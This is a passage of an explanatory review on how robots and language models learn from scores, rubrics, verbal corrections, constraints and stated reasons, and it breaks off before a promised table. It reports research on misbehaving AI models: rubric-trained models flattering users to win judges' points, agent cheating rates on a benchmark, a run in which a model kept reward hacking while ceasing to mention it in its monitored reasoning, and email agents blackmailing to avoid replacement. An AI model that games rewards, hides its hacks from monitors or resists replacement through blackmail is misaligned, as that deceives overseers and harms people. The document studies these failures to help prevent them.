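where w is the teacher's true weights and the noise has variance σ². Finding w from observations like this is linear regression. In the Bayesian version, the learner starts with a best guess μ for the weights and a table Σ of how uncertain it is about each one, and updates the guess after every comment:

new μ = μ + Σf (ζ − f · μ) / (f · Σf + σ²)

The bracket is the difference between the sentiment the learner received and the sentiment it predicted. The term Σf divides the correction among the features in the target, giving more to those the learner is less certain about. The learner also becomes more certain about those features, so later comments affect them less.

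Suppose the robot tracks three features of each run: near the laptop, slow, and cup tilted. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The robot's initial guess for every weight is 0, with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The first run has all three faults, and the owner's comment has a sentiment of −10.

If the owner says "bad", the target is all three features. The denominator is 3 + 1 = 4, and each weight falls to −10/4 = −2.5. If the owner says "I don't like it near the laptop", the target is one feature and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. The weight on the laptop falls to −5 and the other two stay at 0. (It doesn't fall all the way to −10 because the robot attributes half of the sentiment to noise.)

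More scores can close the gap if the runs differ in the right way. The table adds runs that are slow and tilted but stay away from the laptop, and the owner rates each of them 0.

| Feedback | Near laptop | Slow | Cup tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| "Bad", then one run rated 0 | −3.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| "Bad", then four runs rated 0 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't like it near the laptop" | −5 | 0 | 0 |

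The scores move the robot's weights toward those that the sentence gave at once, and the weights may not have to get very close to change the robot's choice. Say the robot must choose between a quick, level path past the laptop and a slow path around it on which the cup tilts. After "bad" alone, it predicts a score of −2.5 for the quick path and −5 for the slow one, so it goes past the laptop. After one more score, it predicts −3.75 for the quick path and −2.5 for the slow one, so it goes around.

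That is a decent result for scores, but the second run was well chosen and the robot had only three features to consider. If that run had repeated all three faults, another "bad" would have lowered the three weights equally, without showing which one mattered. In either case, a flat prohibition becomes a weight, which enough reward elsewhere can outweigh.

### How people teach when they can say anything

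Sumers and colleagues tested the method on free-form comments. They recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs. In each of ten eight-second rounds, one person steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other could see the values, which ran from −10 to 10, and sent messages after each round. A shape's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its form determined how large the value was.

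Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6% (some rounds had more than one form). The teachers tended to start with descriptions, such as which colours were bad, and switched to praise as their partners improved. This fits the view that a score is enough fairly well, since a learner who has the main idea often needs only "good job", but the teachers mostly didn't begin with praise. Imperative feedback may have been rare because describing the best set of objects to collect is harder than naming a good colour.

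The researchers then built three artificial learners:

- The "literal" learner applied the regression as above, with word lists to recognise colours and shapes.
- The "pragmatic" learner added two assumptions about how people talk. It took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered the weights of any features that the teacher left out.
- The third was a neural network that learned to predict the teacher's values directly from the comment and the learner's last round. It trained on records of the human pairs.

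Another 148 people taught these learners live. Over the ten rounds, the literal learner earned an average of 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of also seeing their own score after each round. The pragmatic learner, a simple regression with some assumptions about conversation, thus came close to human performance.

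In a separate test, the researchers gave each learner comments from many different teachers, and in some trials they used only one form of comment. The pragmatic learner did best with descriptive feedback, averaging 58.2%, but it did nearly as well with evaluative feedback (praise and blame), averaging 50.4%. With imperative feedback it averaged 31.7%.

The game favoured the method. Only a few colours and shapes could matter, both players could see them, and the players had common words for all of them. The game was also a search for good things to collect, so its results are less informative about prohibitions. The neural network mishandled descriptions with a negative sentiment, which teachers seldom used, and "I don't like it near the laptop" is a comment of that kind. The pragmatic learner's second assumption would also do harm here. Marking down whatever the teacher leaves out makes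 sense in a game where "pink squares are good" implies that the other shapes are worth less. A robot that did the same after the owner's complaint about the laptop would mark down slowness and tilt, and with the settings from the example it would end up penalising both more than being near the laptop.

### Written criteria that add up to a score

In the current form of this view, developers use words to define the score. In rubric-based training, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria for a task and assigns points to each. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points. The developers then train the model to earn higher totals, typically by having it answer the same request several times and making the answers with above-average totals more likely.

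This is useful for tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical and scientific questions in this way. It gave better medical answers than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings made without written criteria. Showing the judge the whole list of criteria and having it give one overall score worked better than adding up the points with fixed weights.

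The coffee robot's rubric might award 3 points for reaching the owner, 3 for not spilling and 4 for staying clear of electronics. A robot that takes a careful detour earns all 10. A robot that never leaves the coffee machine earns 7, because it spills nothing and stays away from the laptop. A robot that goes around the laptop and reaches the owner but spills on the carpet also earns 7. The judge's checklist shows which 3 points each robot lost, but a robot that trains on the total gets only the 7.

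Over many attempts, the robot can still learn which changes raise the total, as it did with the extra runs in the table, but these can include changes the owner wouldn't want. With these points, staying at the coffee machine earns more than the 6 points for carrying the cup safely over the laptop. The owner may intend that, or it may be an unintended result of the points chosen. The owner can adjust the points but has to anticipate every such trade-off.

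Language models find loopholes of this kind too. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that models trained with rubrics began to open answers by complimenting the user's question, or close them by praising the answer itself. Both habits can impress a judge without improving the answer, so the researchers added a rubric to catch them.

This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing what it is supposed to measure. Newer models do it less in at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other developers had rates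 above 10%.

These scenarios suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem while still training on scores, though they aren't specifically about rubrics. The remaining cheating rates matter more for agents that work all day. If an agent had 50 independent opportunities to cheat, it would cheat at least once about a third of the time at a rate of 0.8%, and 88% of the time at 4.1%. Gray Swan's target is a rate very close to zero.

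### Rewards as messages

Reward hacking happens when a learner treats the score as the thing to maximise. People who give rewards and punishments often don't mean them as a score to maximise.

An owner might say "good" whenever a robot steps towards them with coffee and say nothing when it steps back. A robot that takes "good" to mean that the step was right will reach the owner, but one that tries to collect as many "goods" as possible will step back and forth for as long as the owner keeps talking. Psychologists and computer scientists call this loop a positive reward cycle. When someone's feedback contains such a cycle, it suggests that they are commenting on the learner's actions rather than handing out rewards, because a learner that only maximized reward would repeat the loop instead of finishing the task.

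Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looked for these loops. They asked people to help train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each participant saw 24 single moves, one for every possible step on a three-by-three grid, and responded to each on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats.

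Of the 39 participants in the main analysis, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. To identify positive cycles that mixed rewards with punishments, the researchers used the participants' own opinions about which mixtures a dog would prefer to nothing, so the count doesn't depend on an arbitrary weighting of shocks against biscuits. A dog walking one six-step loop through the flowerbeds and back to the start would have collected an average net reward of 1.2, where a few treats count as 1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 other people, 36 of the 40 who could use only physical rewards and punishments produced a cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could use only praise and scolding.

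The experiments in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* support the same conclusion. People expected a punishment that only carried a message to work as well as one that imposed a loss on the recipient, and in some situations they preferred the first kind.

This counts heavily against using human praise and blame directly as a reward to maximise, but less against the broader view. Jeon and colleagues interpret a +1 or a −1 as evidence about what the person wants, and a robot that does this has no reason to walk in circles. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had earlier built learning algorithms that treat human feedback as distinct messages whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy, and the absence of feedback can also be a message.

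But then the learner has to know which code the trainer is using, and people use different ones. About 15 of the participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, and punished steps onto the flowerbeds. Using only a slider, this second group signalled where the dog was allowed to go, which is close to stating a limit. A dog that assumed the first code would conclude from their feedback that walking away from the house was correct. One sentence explaining the trainer's code would have prevented this mistake.

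### Scoring a model's written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour itself. Google reported a case in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before answering, so developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google analysed an existing small training run that had acted directly on this reasoning, to estimate the effect of such training.

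Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the features of the model's solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who saw only the second figure might have thought that the model was hacking less. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

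If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, which is only a rough assumption, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by about 10%. The model had mostly learned to stop mentioning hacking. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

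The regression example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model cheats, admits it in its reasoning and gets a low score for the whole attempt. The score doesn't identify whether the cheating or the admission was wrong, and the model may be able to raise it by dropping either. The model loses nothing by dropping the admission but may lose the reward for finishing the task if it stops cheating, so it isn't very surprising when it keeps cheating and stops admitting it.

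A defender of scores can fairly reply that this score was faulty. The engineers didn't want to penalise honest reasoning, and a score that depended only on the solution would not have penalised it. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. So the claim that some reward function captures what the engineers wanted still stands. The reply is less reassuring about training in practice, because the engineers knew what they wanted and training on the score still produced something else. They discovered this by reading what the model wrote and comparing it with what the model did.

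According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, or using those systems' outputs as a training signal. Thezvi doubts that developers have yet trained on reasoning in this way hard enough to make it much less useful for monitoring, and thinks monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons. Even so, the policy limits what a developer should turn into a score, because the reasoning is useful as evidence only while the model has little to gain by changing what it writes.

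## The case for stating limits and relevant features in words

Google's policy against scoring a model's reasoning is a limit because it applies no matter how useful the extra training signal would be. "Don't carry drinks over my laptop" is the same kind of rule, and a learner changes its meaning by turning it into one weight among others. Researchers who favour stating limits in words usually want the learner to keep them separate from the reward. They also want the teacher to name the features that matter, because the word "electronics" identifies a feature that would remain unclear even after a thousand demonstrations in the wrong room.

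### A cap instead of a price

Suppose crossing the laptop saves the owner time worth 5 points but has a 10% chance of causing a spill, for which the designers have set a penalty of 20 points. The expected penalty is 2 points per crossing, so crossing is worth 3 points more than the detour, and the robot always crosses. The designers could instead remove the penalty and limit spills to, say, 1% of deliveries. Always crossing would cause spills in 10% of deliveries, so the limit rules out that policy however valuable the owner's time is.

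With the cap, the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process. The robot looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h

where J_R(π) is the total reward the robot can expect, J_C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and h is the threshold. Here the cost is the number of spills per delivery, and h is 0.01.

This is a soft constraint, so a robot can cross on one delivery in ten, spill coffee on 1% of deliveries, and stay within the cap. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bound on the expected total cost doesn't guarantee safety in every state. An owner who means "never" should count crossings instead of spills and set the threshold to zero. The robot could meet a threshold of zero spills only by not delivering the coffee, since even the detour carries some risk.

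Someone who thinks a score is enough can answer that 20 was simply the wrong price. Above 50, crossing no longer pays. Nobody has to guess that figure either, because a training program can raise the price until the robot meets the cap. The price is then called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the program updates it after each round of deliveries:

new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_C − h))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. If η is 100 and λ starts at 0, each round in which the robot crosses adds 100 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 9 to λ. After six rounds λ is 54 and the robot takes the detour. The same method works on language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harmfulness below a threshold that the user sets. Whenever the harm exceeds the threshold, the weight on harm increases.

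This is a good reply, but it concedes that someone must still say what counts as a violation and how much of it is acceptable, because the program needs J_C and h. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should specify these things when a requirement is non-negotiable. A cap of 1% means something by itself, and anyone can check whether the robot meets it. The effect of a penalty of 50 depends on what everything else is worth. If the owner is in a hurry and the time saved is worth 10, the penalty has to be 100. Designers can also weaken a limit by lowering its penalty and pass this off as routine tuning, whereas moving a cap from 1% to 5% visibly changes the rule.

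Finding a fixed penalty by hand is also slow. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network could use at most half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. They still accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a model that stays within a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

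The multiplier λ also never settles if the deliveries continue. Once the robot takes the detour, it spills nothing, and λ falls by 1 each round until it drops below 50. The robot then crosses for one round, λ jumps by 9, and the cycle repeats. Over time the robot crosses in one round out of ten, which is the most the cap allows. No fixed value of λ produces this behaviour. The robot always crosses if λ is below 50, never crosses if it is above 50, and has no reason to prefer either route at exactly 50.

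Some limits can't be expressed as a fixed weight in an agent's reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. No fixed weighting of its rewards makes the agent learn to do this, so the paper's method keeps updating the weights while the agent works. A flat ban can usually be expressed as a fixed penalty, provided the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain by breaking the ban.

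### Turning sentences into constraints

An owner won't write J_C as a formula. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) aimed to let users state limits in ordinary English. They built a benchmark, HazardWorld, which includes a simple grid and a simulated robot among obstacles.

On the grid, an agent moves around a 13-by-13 map, of which it sees the 7-by-7 area around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The map also contains lava, water and grass, and before each run the agent receives a sentence that restricts its contact with one of them. Crowd workers wrote 984 of these sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. There are three kinds:

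- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter something, such as lava that its special shoes can withstand five times.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, such as more than two steps from water.
- Sequential constraints apply only after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

These sentences state limits and don't help the agent find the key. An instruction such as "go round the laptop" is a plan for one delivery, while a limit such as "not over the laptop" applies to whatever the robot does next. Yang and colleagues therefore built their agent in two parts, so that it could learn a new task without relearning the limits.

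The constraint interpreter takes in the sentence and the visible part of the map. It produces a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks the forbidden cells, and the number of violations the sentence allows. For sequential constraints, it also keeps a record of where the agent has been, so that it marks water as forbidden only after the agent has walked on grass. The policy network receives the map, the mask and a running count of violations against the number allowed, and chooses a move.

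The researchers first trained the interpreter on records of an agent moving at random, with the true violations marked. They then trained the policy network, using the interpreter's output to supply the costs. They kept costs separate from rewards partly because very large penalties can make training unstable and leave an agent that refuses to move, which is a practical problem for anyone trying to enforce a flat ban that way.

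In the main test, they gave the agent sentences it had never seen and changed the value of the key from 3 points to −3, so it had to change its behavior while still obeying the limits. Across HazardWorld, their agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the agents they compared it with, and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. One of these other agents processed the sentence and the map together in a single network. The two-part agent could also obey several sentences at once without retraining, because its masks can be added together.

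Those are best cases, and Yang and colleagues consider the benchmark far from solved. The test sentences were new wordings of constraints that had all appeared in training, so the agent was not tested on new rules. Someone also had to program the true violations to train the interpreter, which is the expert work that plain English was supposed to replace.

Pre-trained language models have largely removed the need for such an interpreter. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used two such models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*. GPT-3.5 rewrote the user's sentence as a short, clear ban. A smaller model then converted the ban and a written description of the agent's situation into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. The program counted a violation when the similarity exceeded a threshold,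 so nobody had to write code defining a violation.

On one layout of HazardWorld's grid, this method caught 98% of violations, and about 90% of the cases it flagged were real. On another, which was all lava except for one winding path, the agent committed 3.2 violations per run, compared with 6.8 when the researchers left out the rewriting step. Lou and colleagues didn't test their method against Yang's agent. Their method also seems ill suited to rules about the order of events, because it compares the ban with one moment at a time. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) addresses such rules by training a model to match sentences with whole runs.

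*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) has a language model write the cost function itself. The model receives a description of the limit and of what the agent can observe, and it returns a short program that outputs 1 for unsafe situations and 0 for safe ones. The model is also told to count some near misses as unsafe. An owner's programmer could read such a function and check whether it covers phones before the robot carries anything. Lou and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging violations directly, and that GPT-4 was better but still did worse than their method. Models have improved so much since then that this result is probably no longer a reason to avoid asking them to judge violations.

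Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, test an agent that infers a limit from runs labelled as good or bad. Despite the paper's title, no sentence states the limit in their experiment. The test used a five-by-five grid with one dangerous cell, and later two. A version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a dangerous cell, but it reached the goal in only 20% of runs. An agent that never left the start would also avoid every dangerous cell, so the safety record alone doesn't show that the method works. When the researchers programmed the dangerous cells in by hand, the same model reached the goal in 90% of runs, with fewer than 0.1 violations per run. Ten trials on such a small grid are weak evidence, but they favour telling the agent where the danger is.

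### Learning a rule and its words together

A correction may contain a word a robot can't connect with anything it sees. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built a learner for this situation. The learner has to stack ten coloured blocks into one tower. It knows there may be rules, but not what they are. It can measure the colour of each block but doesn't know any colour words. When it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks" and points at the tower or at a block that no longer fits anywhere.

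The sentence could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The learner resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the correction makes sense. If the teacher points at the top two blocks of the tower, either the rule is about red blocks and the upper block must be red and the lower one not blue, or the rule is about blue blocks and the lower block must be blue and the upper one not red.

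Suppose the learner thinks the upper block is 80% likely to be red and the lower one 30% likely to be blue. The first explanation then has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the second 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. After this one correction, the learner can be 90% confident both that the rule is about red blocks and that the upper block is red, and its belief that the lower one is blue falls to 10%.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this learner with one that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing. The learner that used the words made fewer mistakes on all four sets of rules, with 50 towers each. In the simplest problem, with a single rule, the other learner ended up with 25 rules about particular shades. The advantage of words was clear when three rules all mentioned red, because a correction about one rule helped with the others, and smaller when three rules involved six different colours. Most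 of the effort went into learning the colour words, and the teacher made this easier than a real person would by always being right and always using the same phrasing.

Lascarides and colleagues later studied how much the generality of a stated rule matters. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a simulated agent builds toy trucks from parts that may fit physically but still break a rule. One rule is that the coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow. If the teacher replaces a yellow part with a red one, the agent can't tell whether yellow is forbidden or red is required, or whether the rule applies to all trucks.

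Three of the learners knew the names of the parts. The first learned nothing else from corrections, the second stored each correction as a separate case, and the third received the general rule, such as "dump trucks have a dumper". Over 30 series of 40 building tasks, the third made the fewest errors. Storing cases gave no reliable advantage over knowing the names alone. All three recognised parts about equally well, so the improvement came from the rules.

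The stored cases were very narrow. A typical one forbids a blue cabin of one type in a dump truck when a red cabin of another type is available, a situation that may seldom recur. Park and colleagues didn't let this learner look for patterns across its cases, and one that did might catch up somewhat. The simulated teacher also always stated the rule at the right level of generality, whereas real owners say "my laptop" when they mean anything that coffee would ruin.

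### Words for features, demonstrations for weights

FLEX, the system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, tries to handle such imprecise comments. The robot makes a delivery using its current features and weights, and the owner comments on what went wrong. A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the list of features in three steps:

1. ADD: The model judges whether the existing features can account for the comment. If they can't, it names one new feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
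2. GENERALIZE: The model writes down the likely intent behind the comment, then checks whether any feature should be broader to match it. The distance to the laptop may become the distance to electronic devices.
3. MASK: The model goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

This order lets new features become broader and ensures that the model selects what to remove only after every feature has its final form. FLEX uses the comment only to identify which features matter, then uses demonstrations only to estimate their weights, through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

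This division of labour makes sense because demonstrations are much easier to interpret with a short list of features. If the list includes the bowl and the laptop, a path that curves past the bowl and away from the laptop could mean that the owner likes having the cup near the bowl. Leaving the bowl off the list rules out that explanation, so the curve must be due to the laptop.

GENERALIZE partly addresses the problem of scope. In one test scene, the robot's descriptions of the laptop and the phone both include the properties "metal" and "electronic". No path around those two objects could show which property the owner cares about. The instruction "Don't spill on my laptop" makes it fairly obvious that the property is "electronic" to anyone who knows that coffee damages electronics. But the model may broaden a feature only to properties on the robot's lists. If none of them corresponds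 to "ruined by liquid", the rule won't cover the papers on the desk.

Earlier systems made only some of these edits. ALGAE adds features, and GIFT broadens them. Hwang and colleagues' Masked IRL uses language to identify which parts of the robot's input should not affect the reward.

The FLEX researchers tested every combination of the three edits on a nine-by-nine grid, in a kitchen with a stove and a kettle to avoid and in a landscape with lava and a swamp. In the kitchen, the comment was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the initial features determined which edits were necessary. The table gives the average reward, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. The "remove only" method starts with as many features as the language model can suggest and deletes the irrelevant ones. The "single request" method asks the same language model for a complete new list.

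| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Remove only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's own operations, so it isn't surprising that systems with only one of those operations did worse. The last column is more informative, because the single request could have produced any of the edits but often didn't. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might need much less guidance.

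In 105 separate trials of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one comment in six would lead to at least one wrong edit, though the high scores in the table suggest that many wrong edits do little harm.

### A hidden mistake about scope

The researchers also tried FLEX on a simulated seven-jointed arm that carried a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. The arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed in between. In the coffee version, the owner really wants to protect all electronics:

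1. Only a bowl is on the table. The owner wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the owner says "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop and draws the cup towards it, so the owner tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the owner says "Good, don't spill on my laptop."
5. The laptop is gone and only the phone remains. A robot that has learned to avoid laptops carries the coffee over it, and the owner says "Don't spill on my phone too."

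In the fourth scene, the robot behaves perfectly even if it has the wrong rule, and the owner praises it. The praise can't correct the mistake because the owner can't see it. Demonstrations have the same problem with laptops and electronics, except that here it is the teacher who draws the wrong conclusion from behaviour.

FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well in all five scenes. This suggests that it had often broadened "laptop" to "electronics" before the phone appeared. The other systems needed more corrections and got worse as the corrections accumulated, because they picked up irrelevant features and overfitted to the latest scene.

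Twelve people then each corrected FLEX, ALGAE and the "remove only" method, typing five comments to each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they meant and not changing things they wanted left alone. Compared with the "remove only" method, FLEX scored significantly higher only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use and collaboration didn't differ significantly.

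The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' comments with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence. This is an encouraging sign that feedback can work even when it is worded imprecisely. But the researchers had chosen the preference in advance and showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's, so the study tested whether people can describe a difference they can see. That is easier than stating a limit of their own that they may never have thought about.

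### What FLEX leaves out

FLEX can't use corrections about degree. If the laptop is already on the list and the owner says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the part about distance, so the owner has to demonstrate a wider detour.

This is a choice in the design of FLEX and doesn't show that words are bad at expressing degree. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) describes a learner that is told "no, do it gently" and works out from experience what "gently" means. HazardWorld's relational constraints state distances outright. "At least half a metre" may be clearer than a demonstration, since seeing the owner keep the cup half a metre away doesn't show a robot whether 40 centimetres would have been fine.

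FLEX also turns a prohibition back into a penalty that other goals can outweigh. Its reward is a weighted sum, so a robot that has learned to avoid electronics will still carry coffee over a phone if the detour is long enough. Designers could combine the two approaches by using FLEX to establish that the rule covers electronics, and then setting a threshold of zero for passes over them, which would keep the rule a prohibition.

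The most serious weakness is that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which its developers acknowledge works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or surprising ones. If the owner's phone is waterproof and the laptop is borrowed, the robot may broaden the rule to electronics and detour around the phone unnecessarily.

Correcting this could be awkward because FLEX has no operation that narrows a feature. It would have to add the laptop again and remove "electronics", but GENERALIZE runs between those two steps and might broaden the new feature too. If the owner had added "because it isn't mine", the language model would have had less to infer.

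## The case for giving the reasons behind a rule

A reason such as "because it isn't mine" can both narrow and widen a rule. Given that reason, a robot told not to carry coffee over electronics could carry it over the owner's own phone, but would also keep it away from a borrowed book, which the rule alone doesn't cover.

What the robot should do in a new situation depends on why the owner made the rule. The table gives three possible reasons for "don't carry drinks over my laptop" and what each implies for situations the rule doesn't mention.

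| Reason | Coffee over the owner's phone | Coffee over a borrowed book | Empty cup over the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A spill would ruin it" | Avoid | Avoid | Fine |
| "It isn't mine" | Fine | Avoid | Fine |
| "I'm on a video call" | Fine | Fine | Avoid |

A robot that is given only the rule and follows it literally will treat all three situations as fine, which is a mistake whichever reason the owner had. FLEX tries to avoid such mistakes by guessing the intent behind a comment. That should work for a common reason like the first, but it would probably miss the video call.

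The main argument for giving reasons is that a bare rule fails in cases its author didn't foresee, while a learner that knows the reason can work out what to do. Most of the evidence comes from developers training language models on written principles, often with a large amount of text, rather than from people giving feedback on a particular act. These experiments can still show whether a stated reason changes what a model learns from the same examples, and the result probably applies to feedback on a single act, but they can't show how much difference a one-sentence reason would make.

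### Critique, revision and reasoning over a policy

The earliest of these methods is also the closest to verbal feedback. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises its own answers in the light of written principles. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use its first stage as a baseline for a newer method. It has four steps:

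1. The model answers a request without seeing the principles.
2. It receives the principles and writes a critique of its answer.
3. It revises the answer to fix what the critique found.
4. The developers train the model on the revised answer.

The critique is about one answer, much as the owner's comment is about one delivery, but the model criticises itself, using a standard the developers fixed in advance. In the second stage of the original method, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgements become a reward, so the principles reach the learner partly as a score.

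OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The developers give the model a request, a policy, and an instruction to reason about the policy and cite the sections that apply. They then remove the policy from the input and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to recall the relevant part of the policy. A further stage of training rewards answers that a judge finds consistent with the policy.

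With Constitutional AI, the coffee robot would plan a route over the laptop, identify the conflict with a principle, and learn from the corrected route. Deliberative alignment would also train it on the reasoning behind the detour, for example, that the cup is full and coffee damages laptops.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to a situation it didn't cover. In the agentic misalignment test, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and can try to prevent this through blackmail or another unethical act. Their starting model, Qwen 3.6-27B, misbehaved in 79.1% of runs. The rate was 11.6% after the imitation stage of deliberative alignment and 25.1% with the reward-based version.

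Their own method, SIGMA, reduced the rate to 3.8%. As in the earlier method, the model reasons over a written policy, but it also designs its own practice cases. These come in pairs that differ in one fact that changes the right behaviour, such as whether anyone has authorised the agent to act. For a household robot, a pair might be two deliveries that are identical except that one cup is full and the other is empty. A robot that ignores the reason for the rule and treats both alike will get one wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that a policy worked best when it included explanations and balanced avoiding harm with being helpful.

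### Teaching the reasons before the examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem the silent detour posed for the robot. Examples of good behaviour fit several lessons, and a learner may pick the wrong one. "Model Spec" is OpenAI's name for a document that sets out how a model should behave, and the paper uses the term for any such document.

Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of general text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Model spec midtraining adds a stage between the two. The researchers produce many artificial documents that discuss the spec. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* lists internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies among them. The model trains on these documents as it would on any other text, so it learns the principles and why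 they matter before it sees the examples of good behaviour meant to express them.

Li and colleagues tested whether the stated reason makes a difference, using a subject with no moral content. They prepared two specs with the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

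The copy with the affordability spec generalised to favouring cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the American spec generalised to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

The cheese conversations strengthened the intended values beyond what the documents taught. When the researchers trained models on the documents and then only on general conversations, those models showed the intended values less consistently than models also trained on the cheese conversations.

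The link between value and behaviour also has to be explicit. The Decoder reports that in another test, the documents had to explain the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough. Similarly, the owner may teach the agent more by saying "not over the laptop, because it might spill" than by saying "I worry about spills" on Monday and "not over the laptop" on Tuesday.

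### A more serious test

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained the models first on documents about the spec, then on simple, non-agentic conversations in which an assistant follows it.

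The table shows how often two models misbehaved, averaged over the test scenarios. The deliberative alignment baseline used conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, but no midtraining.

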